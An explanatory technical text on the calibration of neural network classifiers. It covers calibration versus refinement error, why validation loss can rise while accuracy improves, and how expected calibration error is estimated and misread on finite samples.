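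Relabelling a model's predictions can't lower the refinement error, since merging or renaming groups adds no information about the labels. If the relabelling never merges two predictions, the refinement error stays the same. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, is a relabelling of this kind, so doubling a network's logits changes the expected loss only by changing the calibration error. Post-hoc calibration can therefore remove calibration error, but only a different model can reduce the grouping loss.

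Berta and colleagues show that, in one idealised setting, multiplying the logits by a single number removes all the calibration error. The inputs come from two equally common classes, whose Gaussian distributions have the same covariance, and the classifier's logit t is a weighted sum of the input's features. The true probability of the first class, given t, is then the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−rt)) for some constant r, which is the number needed. If r is 0.5, for example, the logits are twice as large as they should be. The refinement error and the error rate depend only on the direction of the weights, so rescaling changes neither, while a better direction improves both. The logits of a real network may not follow this pattern.

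The minimum over g is also defined over the whole population. On a finite sample where every prediction is different, each group contains one example, and a sufficiently flexible g could assign probability 1 to every example's label. The estimated refinement error would then be zero, and the whole loss would look like calibration error. Practical estimates therefore restrict g to simple functions or pool similar predictions. Berta and colleagues restrict g to temperature scaling and choose checkpoints by the loss that remains after scaling.

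### Why minimising a proper loss may fail to calibrate

If training could apply any function to the model's predictions, minimising the loss would also remove the calibration error. Błasiok and colleagues state that, for two classes, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function of its predictions would lower a strictly proper loss. A calibrated model can still be far from the best one. A decision tree, which sorts inputs into leaves and predicts one probability per leaf, can change the probability in any leaf without affecting the others. Minimising a proper loss over the population should therefore calibrate the tree, however crudely it divides the inputs.

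Logistic regression doesn't have this freedom. In the earlier example, its logit is a straight line in x, and its lowest possible loss is 0.424 nats. It gives every value of x a different prediction, so it has no grouping loss, and its refinement error equals the irreducible loss of 0.347. The remaining 0.078 is calibration error. We could remove it by changing every prediction between 0.19 and 0.81 to 0.5, every lower prediction to 0 and every higher one to 1. But logistic regression can only tilt or shift its line, and neither would lower the loss further. Błasiok and colleagues use this case to refute a statement in the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default because it optimises log loss.

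Neural networks fall between these cases. They can adjust their outputs much more freely than logistic regression can, but we shouldn't expect them to make arbitrary jumps. For a two-class model f and the squared loss, Błasiok and colleagues therefore consider only corrections that change each prediction v to v + η(v), where the slope of η stays between −1 and 1. The post-processing gap, or pGap, is the largest reduction in expected loss that any such correction achieves while keeping the predictions between 0 and 1.

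They compare this gap with the smooth calibration error:

smCE(f) = max over η of E[(y − f(x)) η(f(x))]

Here η is again limited to a slope of 1 and to values between −1 and 1. It gives positive weight to predictions that are too low and negative weight to predictions that are too high, as far as its slope limit allows. Because of this limit, a tiny change in the predictions can't make the measure jump. The measure is zero exactly when the model is calibrated.

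The central theorem bounds each quantity by the other:

smCE(f)² ≤ pGap(f) ≤ 2 smCE(f)

The proof is short. Adding η to the predictions lowers the expected squared loss by

2 E[(y − f)η] − E[η²]

The first expectation is at most smCE and the second is never negative, so no correction can reduce the loss by more than 2 smCE. For the lower bound, let β be the smooth calibration error and let η be the function that attains it. Adding βη to the predictions reduces the loss by 2β² − β²E[η²], which is at least β² because η never exceeds 1 in absolute value. Clipping the corrected predictions to the range from 0 to 1 never increases the loss.

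For predictions of 0.98 and 0.02 where the true rates are 0.9 and 0.1, the smooth calibration error is 0.038 and the post-processing gap is 0.0064. By the theorem, the gap must lie between 0.0015 and 0.077. This range is wide, but Błasiok and colleagues show that neither constant can be improved.

The theorem fails if cross-entropy simply replaces squared loss. Push the two predictions towards 1 and 0, and the smooth calibration error approaches 0.05 while the possible saving in cross-entropy becomes infinite. Błasiok and colleagues solve this by correcting the logits instead of the probabilities, with shifts of at most 4 and the same slope limit. A matching version of the calibration error, defined on logits, then satisfies

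2 smCE*² ≤ pGap* ≤ 4 smCE*

and smCE* is never smaller than the ordinary smCE. A network whose cross-entropy can't be lowered much by a gentle correction of its logits must therefore be nearly calibrated, even if its loss is far above the minimum.

"Nearly calibrated" here means having a low smooth calibration error. The logistic regression curve is off by 0.118 on average, but its smooth calibration error is only about 0.012. Its predictions are too high just below x = 1 and too low just above it. Smooth calibration error weights these errors by a function of the prediction with a limited slope. Since the predictions are all close to 0.81, the errors get similar weights and largely cancel. Błasiok and colleagues describe the curve as severely miscalibrated, which is correct if calibration is measured by the average gap. A user who relies on each stated probability might want a stricter measure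 than the one in the theorem.

### Why large networks may be calibrated anyway

The theorem gives a condition that a calibrated network must satisfy, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. Błasiok and colleagues offer three reasons to think it might. The first is that a few extra layers could carry out any gentle correction. If such a correction would noticeably lower the test loss, the builders of a state-of-the-art network would probably have added the layers and trained again. This is an informal argument about what practitioners do, and it assumes that retraining would find the improvement.

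The second reason starts from a proved result. Suppose a training method finds the model with the lowest value of

expected squared loss + λ × complexity

among a family of models that includes every gently corrected version of its members. Suppose too that a correction raises the complexity by at most 1. Correcting the chosen model then adds at most λ to the penalty, so it can't save more than λ in loss, or the method would have chosen the corrected model. Its post-processing gap is at most λ and its smooth calibration error at most √λ. With λ = 0.01, the bound on the error is 0.1. To apply this to ordinary networks, one has to believe that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, behaves as if it were penalising complexity in a suitable way. Many researchers suspect something of the sort, but nobody has identified the penalty.

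The third reason is that gradient descent might easily make a gentle correction in a deep network, and so would make it before training ended. Błasiok and colleagues call this conjecture "informal and speculative".

All three arguments concern the loss on the population, which may remain easy to improve after a network has fitted a small training set. Błasiok and colleagues think this is why the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were poorly calibrated. Newer networks often train on so much data that lowering the training loss is almost the same as lowering the test loss. This fits the pattern Błasiok and colleagues cite, in which some recent image classifiers and language models are well calibrated without correction. But the theorem works in both directions, so saying that no gentle correction would lower the loss on new data is almost the same as saying that the network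 is calibrated. The explanation therefore depends on why training would produce such a network, which has not been proved.

Later work has closed some of the gaps. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, replace the population loss with the loss on n training examples and the abstract complexity with an ordinary penalty on the squared size of the model. With probability at least 1 − δ,

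smCE ≤ √(λ + optimisation error) + 6R + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where R measures how easily the family of models can fit random labels. A small λ improves the first term but lets the model fit more noise, so the bound is best at some intermediate penalty. Their concrete guarantees cover kernel methods, which predict from weighted similarities to the training examples. Even there, the assumption that the family contains all its own corrected versions holds for one kernel with a single input variable and fails in the other cases they examine, for which they prove a slower rate. They don't prove a guarantee for deep networks.

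Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the equivalence to many classes and to language models, counting differently worded answers with the same meaning as one class. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, lowering the probability of its top answer on those questions would reduce its loss. They prove that the top answer is calibrated exactly when no such improvement is possible. They assume that pretraining removes these improvements, and support this with experiments and a proof of a weaker result about slightly larger networks. They also argue, with a partial proof, that a model can make these corrections only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely each kind of answer is.

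## How training loss, validation loss and accuracy come apart

As an image classifier trains, its validation loss often reaches a minimum and then climbs, even though training loss keeps falling and validation accuracy keeps improving. This can happen because the loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error. As the network gets better at telling the classes apart, its refinement error falls, but its calibration error can rise by more. The usual cause is that the logits keep growing after the network has fitted the training examples, which greatly increases the loss on the few validation examples it gets wrong.

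### Larger logits after a perfect fit

With two classes, the loss on an example depends only on its margin m, which is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other class:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−m))

The margin is positive if the network's answer is right and negative if it is wrong. The loss falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can therefore lower its training loss further, but only by increasing the margins. Multiplying all its logits by a number above one always increases them.

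Suppose every training example has a margin of 2. Nine of ten validation examples also have a margin of 2, and the tenth is misclassified with a margin of −1. The table shows what happens as the logits grow.

| Logits multiplied by | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation accuracy | Average validation confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.246 | 90% | 0.866 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.229 | 90% | 0.972 |
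| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.402 | 90% | 0.998 |
| 8 | 0.0000001 | 0.800 | 90% | 1.000 |

Increasing the multiplier changes none of the answers, so accuracy stays constant. Validation loss falls at first, because the combined loss on the nine right answers falls by more than the loss on the wrong one rises. It is lowest, at 0.214, when the multiplier is about 1.5. After that, the loss on the right answers can barely fall further, and each additional unit of the multiplier adds about 0.1 to the average loss.

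### Why training keeps enlarging the weights

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that training a linear classifier has much the same effect as this multiplier. Their classifier computes a logit w·x from the input x and a vector of weights w. They assume that the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some w gives every training example a positive margin. Cross-entropy then has no minimum at any finite w. After t steps of gradient descent with a small fixed step size, the weights are

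w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. It points in the maximum-margin direction, which puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, so ŵ ln t eventually dominates.

The logarithm arises because, for a large margin m, the loss and the size of its slope are both close to e^(−m). Once the weights have settled on a direction, they and the smallest margin, g, grow at a rate proportional to e^(−g). Leaving out constants, dg/dt = e^(−g), so g = ln t and the training loss is about e^(−g), or 1/t. An example with a margin of 10 also contributes about 150 times less to the gradient than one with a margin of 5, so the examples nearest the boundary eventually determine the direction of the weights.

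If a validation example is on the wrong side of the maximum-margin boundary, with margin −a under ŵ, its margin after t steps is about −a ln t, so its loss is about a ln t. One such example is enough to make the validation loss grow without limit. Each tenfold increase in the number of steps cuts the training loss to about a tenth and adds 2.3a to the loss on that example.

Accuracy can improve in the meantime because the weights are still changing direction. The distance between their direction and the maximum-margin direction shrinks roughly like 1/ln t, so halving the distance reached after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps. Soudry and colleagues expect this movement to improve accuracy on new data for many datasets, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

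They extend the result to many classes, and to deep networks only when gradient descent trains a single layer and the hidden units eventually stop switching on and off. In their experiment, Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, reached a different direction.

To see whether ordinary networks behave similarly, they trained a convolutional network without regularisation on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

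| Epoch | Length of the weight vector | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

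Validation loss more than doubled while validation error fell by 3.5 percentage points. The weights grew by 6.7 from epoch 50 to epoch 400, an eightfold increase in training time, and by 7.2 over the next tenfold increase, to epoch 4,000. This is close to logarithmic growth. Training loss fell faster than the linear theory predicts. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000 it fell by a factor of about three, while a 1/t rate would have halved it.

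The table gives less support to the idea that accuracy keeps improving after a perfect fit. Nearly all the improvement came by epoch 400, when the network still misclassified a few training examples. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, when training error was zero, validation error fell by only 0.02 percentage points, or two images in 10,000.

The mistakes became extremely confident. If they accounted for all of the validation loss at epoch 4,000, their average loss would be 1.18/0.089, or about 13 nats, which corresponds to a probability of roughly two in a million on the correct class. Soudry and colleagues say that the rising loss "does not actually represent the model getting worse" and recommend watching the validation error instead. This is reasonable for someone who only needs the predicted class, but the later network would be worse for someone who relies on the probabilities.

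### Which examples raise the validation loss

Guo and colleagues drew attention to this pattern with a training curve from a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. At epoch 250 they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, to a tenth of its value. Test loss and test error both dropped immediately. Over the rest of training, the test loss rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. They rescaled the loss to fit it on the same plot as the error, so the curve shows when the loss rose but not by how many nats.

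Guo and colleagues conclude that the network gains accuracy "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". That phrase suggests a trade-off, but the curve shows only that the two changes happen together. Scaling up the logits doesn't correct any wrong answers, and temperature scaling would reduce the overconfidence while keeping the extra accuracy.

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, investigated the rise in test loss by averaging the loss separately over right and wrong answers. They trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, cutting the learning rate by a factor of 10 after epochs 150 and 250. Test loss rose markedly after epoch 150. The average loss on correctly classified images kept falling, so the whole increase came from the misclassified ones. The predicted distributions became more concentrated for both groups,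 so confidence increased in wrong answers as well as right ones. The gap between confidence and accuracy began to widen at about the same time.

They attribute this to growing weights, which enlarge the logits. To check this, they compared the cross-entropy network with networks trained on focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that puts less weight on examples the network already gets right. The cross-entropy network's last-layer weights were smaller than those of the other networks at first, but became larger between epochs 150 and 250, as the network was becoming miscalibrated.

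The groups of right and wrong answers change during training. If a network corrects its easiest mistakes, the average loss on wrong answers rises even if none of the remaining mistakes has got worse. This can't explain the rise in the overall loss, but it makes the curve for wrong answers hard to interpret by itself.

Venter, Theunissen and Davel (2021), in *Pre-Interpolation Loss Behaviour in Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by following individual examples. They first trained 95 small networks, with hidden layers of 7 to 2,000 units, on 5,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST until each network fitted all the images. In the narrowest networks, validation loss rose after its minimum and accuracy fell, as in textbook overfitting. In the wider ones, loss and accuracy tended to rise together. In another 80 networks of varied depth and width, loss rose more on Fashion-MNIST, a harder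 set of clothing images, than on MNIST.

During the training of four networks, the loss fell for the vast majority of validation examples and rose sharply for a small minority. The examples with extreme losses at the end had been outliers for most of training, and most other examples had never been outliers. Some of the networks' weights grew over the same period.

They counted an example as an outlier if its loss exceeded Q3 + 1.5(Q3 − Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the first and third quartiles of the validation losses. This threshold can be low. If the quartiles were 0.01 and 0.05, it would be 0.11, and an image with a probability of 0.89 on its correct class would be an outlier. An outlier can therefore be classified correctly, but the examples with extreme losses must be misclassified, because the loss on a correct prediction in a ten-class task is at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

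Venter and colleagues use these results to reject a common explanation that accuracy improves because some examples barely cross the decision boundary to the correct side. Borderline examples have moderate losses, so they could not raise the average loss much.

Language models can show a similar pattern for a somewhat different reason. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a conventional model with a billion parameters that was trained on the same 1.5 billion tokens 64 times. Its validation loss eventually rose, yet its scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving. The validation loss depends on the probability of the actual text, whereas a multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model gives the highest probability. For instance, if the loss on the correct option rises from 2.0 to 2.5 and the loss on the best wrong option rises from 1.9 to 3.0,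 the model's answer changes from wrong to right even though both losses increased.

Most language models never reach this stage. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that language model developers watch the test loss closely and stop training before it rises, while people who train image classifiers often continue in order to improve accuracy. They think this explains why the language models they tested were consistently well calibrated before fine-tuning, while image classifiers are not.

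### When accuracy falls too

Accuracy can also fall as validation loss rises. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) reports a small experiment in which validation loss was lowest around epochs 4 to 6 and then rose to 1.13. Between epochs 6 and 9, training loss fell by more than 60%, but validation accuracy dropped from 74.8% to 73.6%. This is a small drop in a single run, so some of it may be noise.

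*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such drops when the labels are noisy. The paper studies logistic regression with at least as many parameters as training examples, where the true probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1. The classifier can still fit every training label, including the improbable ones, but this may require a wrongly oriented boundary. Longer training then moves it towards a worse classifier.

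In their simulation, with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the excess loss and excess error were both small at a suitable stopping point but grew once the classifier began to fit all the labels. They prove that if training never stops, the population loss goes to infinity and the average squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities stays above a positive constant. With the best stopping time, this distance shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Finding that time requires knowing the true weights, so the theorem shows that a good stopping point exists but doesn't give a rule for choosing it.

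Wu and colleagues call this squared distance the calibration error. It is a stricter measure than ordinary calibration, but their conclusion also holds for ordinary calibration, because after unlimited training every prediction is close to 0 or 1 while the labels remain uncertain.

For a class of these problems, any classifier that fits all n training labels has an excess error of at least a constant times 1/√(ln n). Under this bound, halving the excess error would require raising the number of examples to the fourth power. Early stopping needs only a polynomial number of examples. Soudry and colleagues' expectation that accuracy will keep improving is therefore more likely to hold for clean labels than for noisy ones.

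Accuracy can also drop temporarily for a reason unrelated to overfitting. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) train fully connected networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, starting from very small weights. They find that accuracy rises quickly, falls, and recovers much later. For one artificial task, they prove that in the limit of vanishing initial weights, accuracy rises to 100%, falls to zero, then returns to 100% and stays there.

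Tiny differences between the logits can decide a network's answer, so early in training it can answer correctly while its loss is still close to the value for equal probabilities. When training accuracy falls along with test accuracy, the training curve can help distinguish the drop from overfitting.

### Overconfidence without memorising

If growing logits cause the rise in test loss, preventing the growth should prevent much of the rise. Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, tested a method that removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, so that an update can't just scale them up. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 labels, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary stochastic gradient descent and gave lower test loss and less overconfidence. Hedges also proves that a simplified version converges to a point where only higher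 confidence could reduce the loss further. The experiment supports the explanation more directly than a training curve can, because it changes the supposed cause.

But a classifier can be overconfident without fitting its training data perfectly. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, study logistic regression under very favourable conditions, with Gaussian inputs, labels that follow a logistic model, and many more examples than parameters. The classifier can't memorise the data, and its weights stay finite. They prove that, as the number of examples n and the number of parameters d grow together at a fixed ratio, the classifier is still overconfident at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1. When d/n is small, the excess confidence is roughly proportional to d/n.

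This result arises because the estimated weight vector tends to be slightly too long and to point in a slightly wrong direction. Suppose the classifier predicts 0.9, a logit of 2.2, and its weight vector is 10% too long. The true logits of the inputs with this prediction then average about 2.0. The error in direction also makes them vary, say with a standard deviation of 0.5. Because the sigmoid curve flattens out at high logits, the inputs with lower logits reduce the average probability more than those with higher logits raise it. The class therefore occurs for about 87% of these inputs, compared with the predicted 90%.

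Simulations with 100 parameters and between 400 and 10,000 examples closely matched the theory. Bai and colleagues also fitted a multi-class logistic regression to 25,000 images from five CIFAR-10 classes, with 3,072 features per image, and again found overconfidence. The overconfidence persisted when they replaced the real labels with ones drawn from a fitted logistic model, so using the wrong type of model for the data can't be the only cause.

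But overconfidence isn't inevitable. They prove that a correctly specified classifier can be underconfident if an unusual curve they designed replaces the sigmoid, though in simulation this happened only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. Their main theorem also assumes no regularisation. Regularisation generally reduces the error if it shrinks the weights without making their direction less accurate. Ordinary estimation error is enough to cause overconfidence, and memorising the training set makes it much worse.

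### Calibration on the training and test data

Both explanations depend on the difference between the training sample and new data. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, measure this difference with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which they estimate by grouping predictions into bins. They start from

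test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

and make two empirical claims. Networks trained with cross-entropy usually have a training ECE close to zero, even when they still make many training errors. And the gap between test and training ECE is usually no larger than the gap between test and training error. If both claims hold, a network that is about as accurate on new data as on its training data must be nearly calibrated.

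Carrell and colleagues trained a small vision transformer to tell cars from trucks, using 10,000 synthetic images. For roughly the first 1,000 updates, test ECE stayed below 0.05, although test error was above 20%. As the network then fitted its training set more closely, its test ECE rose until it was near the test error. Another network was trained on fresh images throughout, and its test ECE stayed at or below 0.05. The same bound held for several other types of network, in this task and in a ten-class version. Carrell and colleagues state that neither claim is universally true, and they have no proof of either.

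Once a network has fitted its training set, a training ECE near zero is weak evidence that it is well calibrated on new data. Accuracy is then 100% in every bin, so the ECE is one minus the average confidence, and it falls towards zero as the logits grow. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with four optimisers. Training ECE was at most 0.006, but test ECE ranged from 0.020 to 0.081. They took the test figures from the step with the best validation result, while the training figures appear to describe a later stage, so the gap at the end of training was probably larger.

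They also tracked the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it bends when the weights change. In a smaller network, curvature and training ECE rose and fell together, with average correlations between 0.63 and 0.92 across five optimisers. On the test data, the correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.98. Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of its updates in different directions, had the lowest correlation and produced unusually large training margins. Low curvature therefore does not reliably indicate good calibration on new data.

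### What growing margins show

Large margins are not bad for calibration in themselves. With K classes, define the margin m as the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. Morosini and colleagues prove that, on any data,

ECE ≤ (K − 1) × average of e^(−m)

On each example, the confidence differs from the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) by at most one minus the probability of the correct class. For K classes and a margin of m, that quantity is at most (K − 1)e^(−m). Increasing the margins of right answers therefore lowers the bound, and once every answer is right, the ECE must shrink as the bound does.

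A single mistake can make the bound useless. If one test example in ten has a margin of −2, it alone contributes 9 × 0.1 × e², or 6.7, to a bound on a quantity that can't exceed 1. If all the logits grow, the margins of wrong answers become more negative. The difference between the two largest logits increases for right and wrong answers alike, so plotting it instead of the margin won't show whether the margins are rising or falling.

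Large margins on training images may also fail to carry over to new images. Morosini and colleagues suggest that some of these margins shrink sharply after a tiny change to the pixels, so similar test images don't have large margins.

Calibration can improve while validation loss rises. In the table of growing logits, the network starts underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.866 and an accuracy of 90%, so a small increase in the logits brings the two closer together. Further growth makes the network overconfident, but the gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed the 10% error rate, because confidence can't go above 1. The loss has no upper limit, and in the last two rows it doubles while the gap rises only from 0.098 to 0.100.

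This may have happened in Soudry and colleagues' run between epochs 400 and 4,000. They didn't report the ECE, but if almost all the confidences were already near 1, it was close to the error rate, which fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. Calibration by this measure would then have improved slightly while validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18.

### Telling inflated confidence from lost skill

Comparing two checkpoints' answers on the same validation examples is a good first step in judging whether a difference in accuracy is real. Suppose that on 10,000 images the later checkpoint corrects 120 of the earlier one's mistakes but makes 80 new ones, for a net gain of 40. If corrections and new mistakes were equally likely, the standard deviation of the net gain would be about √200, or 14, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. A net gain of 10, from 105 corrections and 95 new mistakes, could easily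 be chance.

Venter and colleagues recommend plotting the distribution of losses, which shows whether a few examples are responsible for the rise, instead of relying on the average. The median loss is simpler to compute, but it is easier to misread. At 90% accuracy, the network usually classifies the median example correctly, so a falling median may only show that the network has become more confident in its correct answers.

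A more direct check is to remove the inflation by applying temperature scaling to each checkpoint. We fit the temperature on part of the validation data and compare the losses on the rest. In the table of growing logits, every row has the same loss of 0.214 after this correction, because the rows differ only in scale.

Another hypothetical checkpoint has the same validation loss as the network in the last row, 0.80. It gets eight of the ten validation examples right, with margins of 8, and two wrong, with margins of −4. With the best temperature for each, the loss falls to 0.21 for the network in the last row, whose logits are inflated, but only to 0.36 for this one, which has become worse at telling the classes apart.

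The loss can still rise after temperature scaling without the network getting worse at classification, because a single temperature can't correct every kind of miscalibration. For example, a network might be overconfident about cats and underconfident about dogs. If its accuracy hasn't fallen, it may need a more flexible correction.

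## Measuring calibration from a finite sample

Checking whether a network is overconfident or underconfident requires comparing its probabilities with a limited number of labelled examples. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. ECE is easy to compute, but a small test set makes a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated, and wide bins can make a miscalibrated model look well calibrated. An ECE of 0.03 therefore means little without the number of examples and bins used to compute it.

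### Choosing what to measure and setting data aside

We first decide whether to check the top class, each class or the whole probability vector, depending on how someone will use the smaller probabilities. Top-class and classwise calibration both reduce to yes-or-no problems. For the top class, we record each confidence and whether the answer was right. For classwise calibration, we record each class's predicted probability and whether the example belonged to that class. Calibration of the whole vector doesn't reduce to yes-or-no problems in this way. If every probability is a multiple of 0.1 and we group examples by their vectors, there are 66 possible groups for three classes but 92,378 for ten, so the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would leave most groups empty.

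Calibration must be measured on examples that were not used to train the network or to make any later choice, such as selecting a checkpoint or fitting a temperature. A correction partly fits the noise in the data used to fit it, so it looks better on that data than it really is. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) split the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, into 20,000 for fitting a correction, 5,000 for placing the bins and 25,000 for measuring calibration.

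The number of examples needed depends on how small a calibration error we want to detect. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated tests that wrongly flag a calibrated model 5% of the time. Detecting a calibration error of 2% required more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500, the tests reliably detected only errors above 10%. The simulated predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 1. An accurate image classifier may need fewer examples, because most of its predictions are close to 1, where outcomes are less noisy.

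### From a reliability diagram to a number

To draw a reliability diagram, we sort predictions into bins by confidence and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. The diagram should show how many predictions each bin holds, because the point for a bin with only five predictions can easily land far from the diagonal by chance.

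Suppose a two-class model makes 1,000 predictions on held-out data, and they fall into three bins:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of predictions × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.035 |

The binned ECE is the sum of the last column. With n(b) of the N predictions in bin b,

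ECE = Σ_b (n(b)/N) |acc(b) − conf(b)| = 0.06

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.07. It is useful when a large error in even one range of confidence could harm the user, but a nearly empty bin can determine its value. If the model made one more prediction, with confidence 0.65, and got it wrong, that prediction would be the only one in its bin. The maximum would rise from 0.07 to 0.65, while the ECE would rise only from 0.060 to 0.061.

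Some researchers square the gaps, average the squares and take the square root, which gives 0.061 here. This version puts more weight on large gaps and is never smaller than the ordinary ECE. Kumar and colleagues and Roelofs and colleagues both use it, so we can't compare their figures directly with those of Guo and colleagues, who average the absolute gaps. The meanings of abbreviations also vary between papers. Kumar and colleagues use "TCE" for top-label calibration error, while Roelofs and colleagues use it for true calibration error. Kumar and colleagues also use "MCE", which usually means maximum calibration error, for a classwise measure.

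The placement of the bins also affects the result. Guo and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal-width bins, and 15 bins became the standard choice. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) points out that most of a network's confidences are close to 1, so one or two bins usually account for most of the ECE. With 15 bins, the top one runs from 0.933 to 1 and mixes confidences of 0.94 and 0.999, which imply error rates of 6% and 0.1%. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions, so they are narrow where the predictions are crowded.

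### Classwise ECE

Classwise ECE bins the predicted probabilities of each class separately and averages the results over the K classes:

classwise ECE = (1/K) Σₖ Σ_b (n(b,k)/N) |acc(b,k) − conf(b,k)|

Here n(b,k) counts the examples whose probability for class k falls in bin b, conf(b,k) is the average of those probabilities, and acc(b,k) is the fraction of those examples that belong to class k. Nixon and colleagues call this the static calibration error (SCE), and they call the version with equal-mass bins the adaptive calibration error (ACE). Papers such as *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still use both names. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) warns that a widely used program computes a different quantity under the name SCE. The program aggregates over the classes first, so errors in different classes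 can cancel.

With unlimited data and bins, a model with an SCE of zero must be calibrated classwise, but its whole probability vector can still be miscalibrated. The six-prediction model of Vaicenavicius and colleagues is an example. Nixon and colleagues' statement that only a calibrated model would have an SCE of zero therefore holds only for classwise calibration.

On a task with 1,000 classes, nearly all the probabilities are tiny, and so are their calibration gaps, which can make the average gap misleadingly small. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01 or 0.001.

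The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on validation data, and a variant that does this separately for each class. The results on ImageNet were:

| | No correction | Histogram binning | Histogram binning by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| ECE computed for each class and averaged | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

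Ordinary histogram binning removes 78% of the error as measured by the ordinary ECE, and the variant is worse than no correction. By the other measure, the variant is the best of the three, and histogram binning removes only 19% of the error. Each method does best on the measure that bins predictions the same way it does, so the small ECE of 0.015 partly reflects this match.

Nixon and colleagues also ranked ten networks of the same design by many versions of the calibration error. The average correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was between 0.43 and 0.62 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.11 and 0.35 on MNIST. The ten networks may have been about equally well calibrated, in which case much of the disagreement would be noise and a ranking by any single measure would be unreliable.

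### Errors that come from chance

Take 20 predictions with confidence 0.8 from a perfectly calibrated model. We expect 16 of them to be right, but 14, 15, 17 or 18 would be unremarkable. The average size of the gap between 0.8 and the observed accuracy is about 0.07. For n predictions with confidence p, it is roughly

0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 0.8 in this formula is √(2/π), whatever the confidence. With 1,000 predictions in the bin, the expected gap falls to 0.01. Adding more bins of 20 predictions doesn't reduce the expected ECE, because ECE averages the absolute values of the gaps, and a bin that is too high can't offset one that is too low. Over 15 such bins, the ECE still averages 0.07.

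Roelofs and colleagues demonstrate this with a perfectly calibrated simulated model, whose confidences follow the same distribution as those of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. They drew a million samples of 200 predictions each and computed the ECE with 15 equal-width bins, which was systematically well above zero. In further simulations, they found that the bias grows as the true calibration error shrinks. ECE is therefore least trustworthy for well-calibrated models, including successfully recalibrated ones.

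We can use the bootstrap to estimate how much the ECE would vary from one sample to another. We draw 1,000 predictions at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and compute their ECE. After doing this many times, we take the middle 90% of the results as a 90% interval. Kumar and colleagues compute their intervals from 1,000 such resamples. For the three-bin example, the interval is roughly 0.04 to 0.08.

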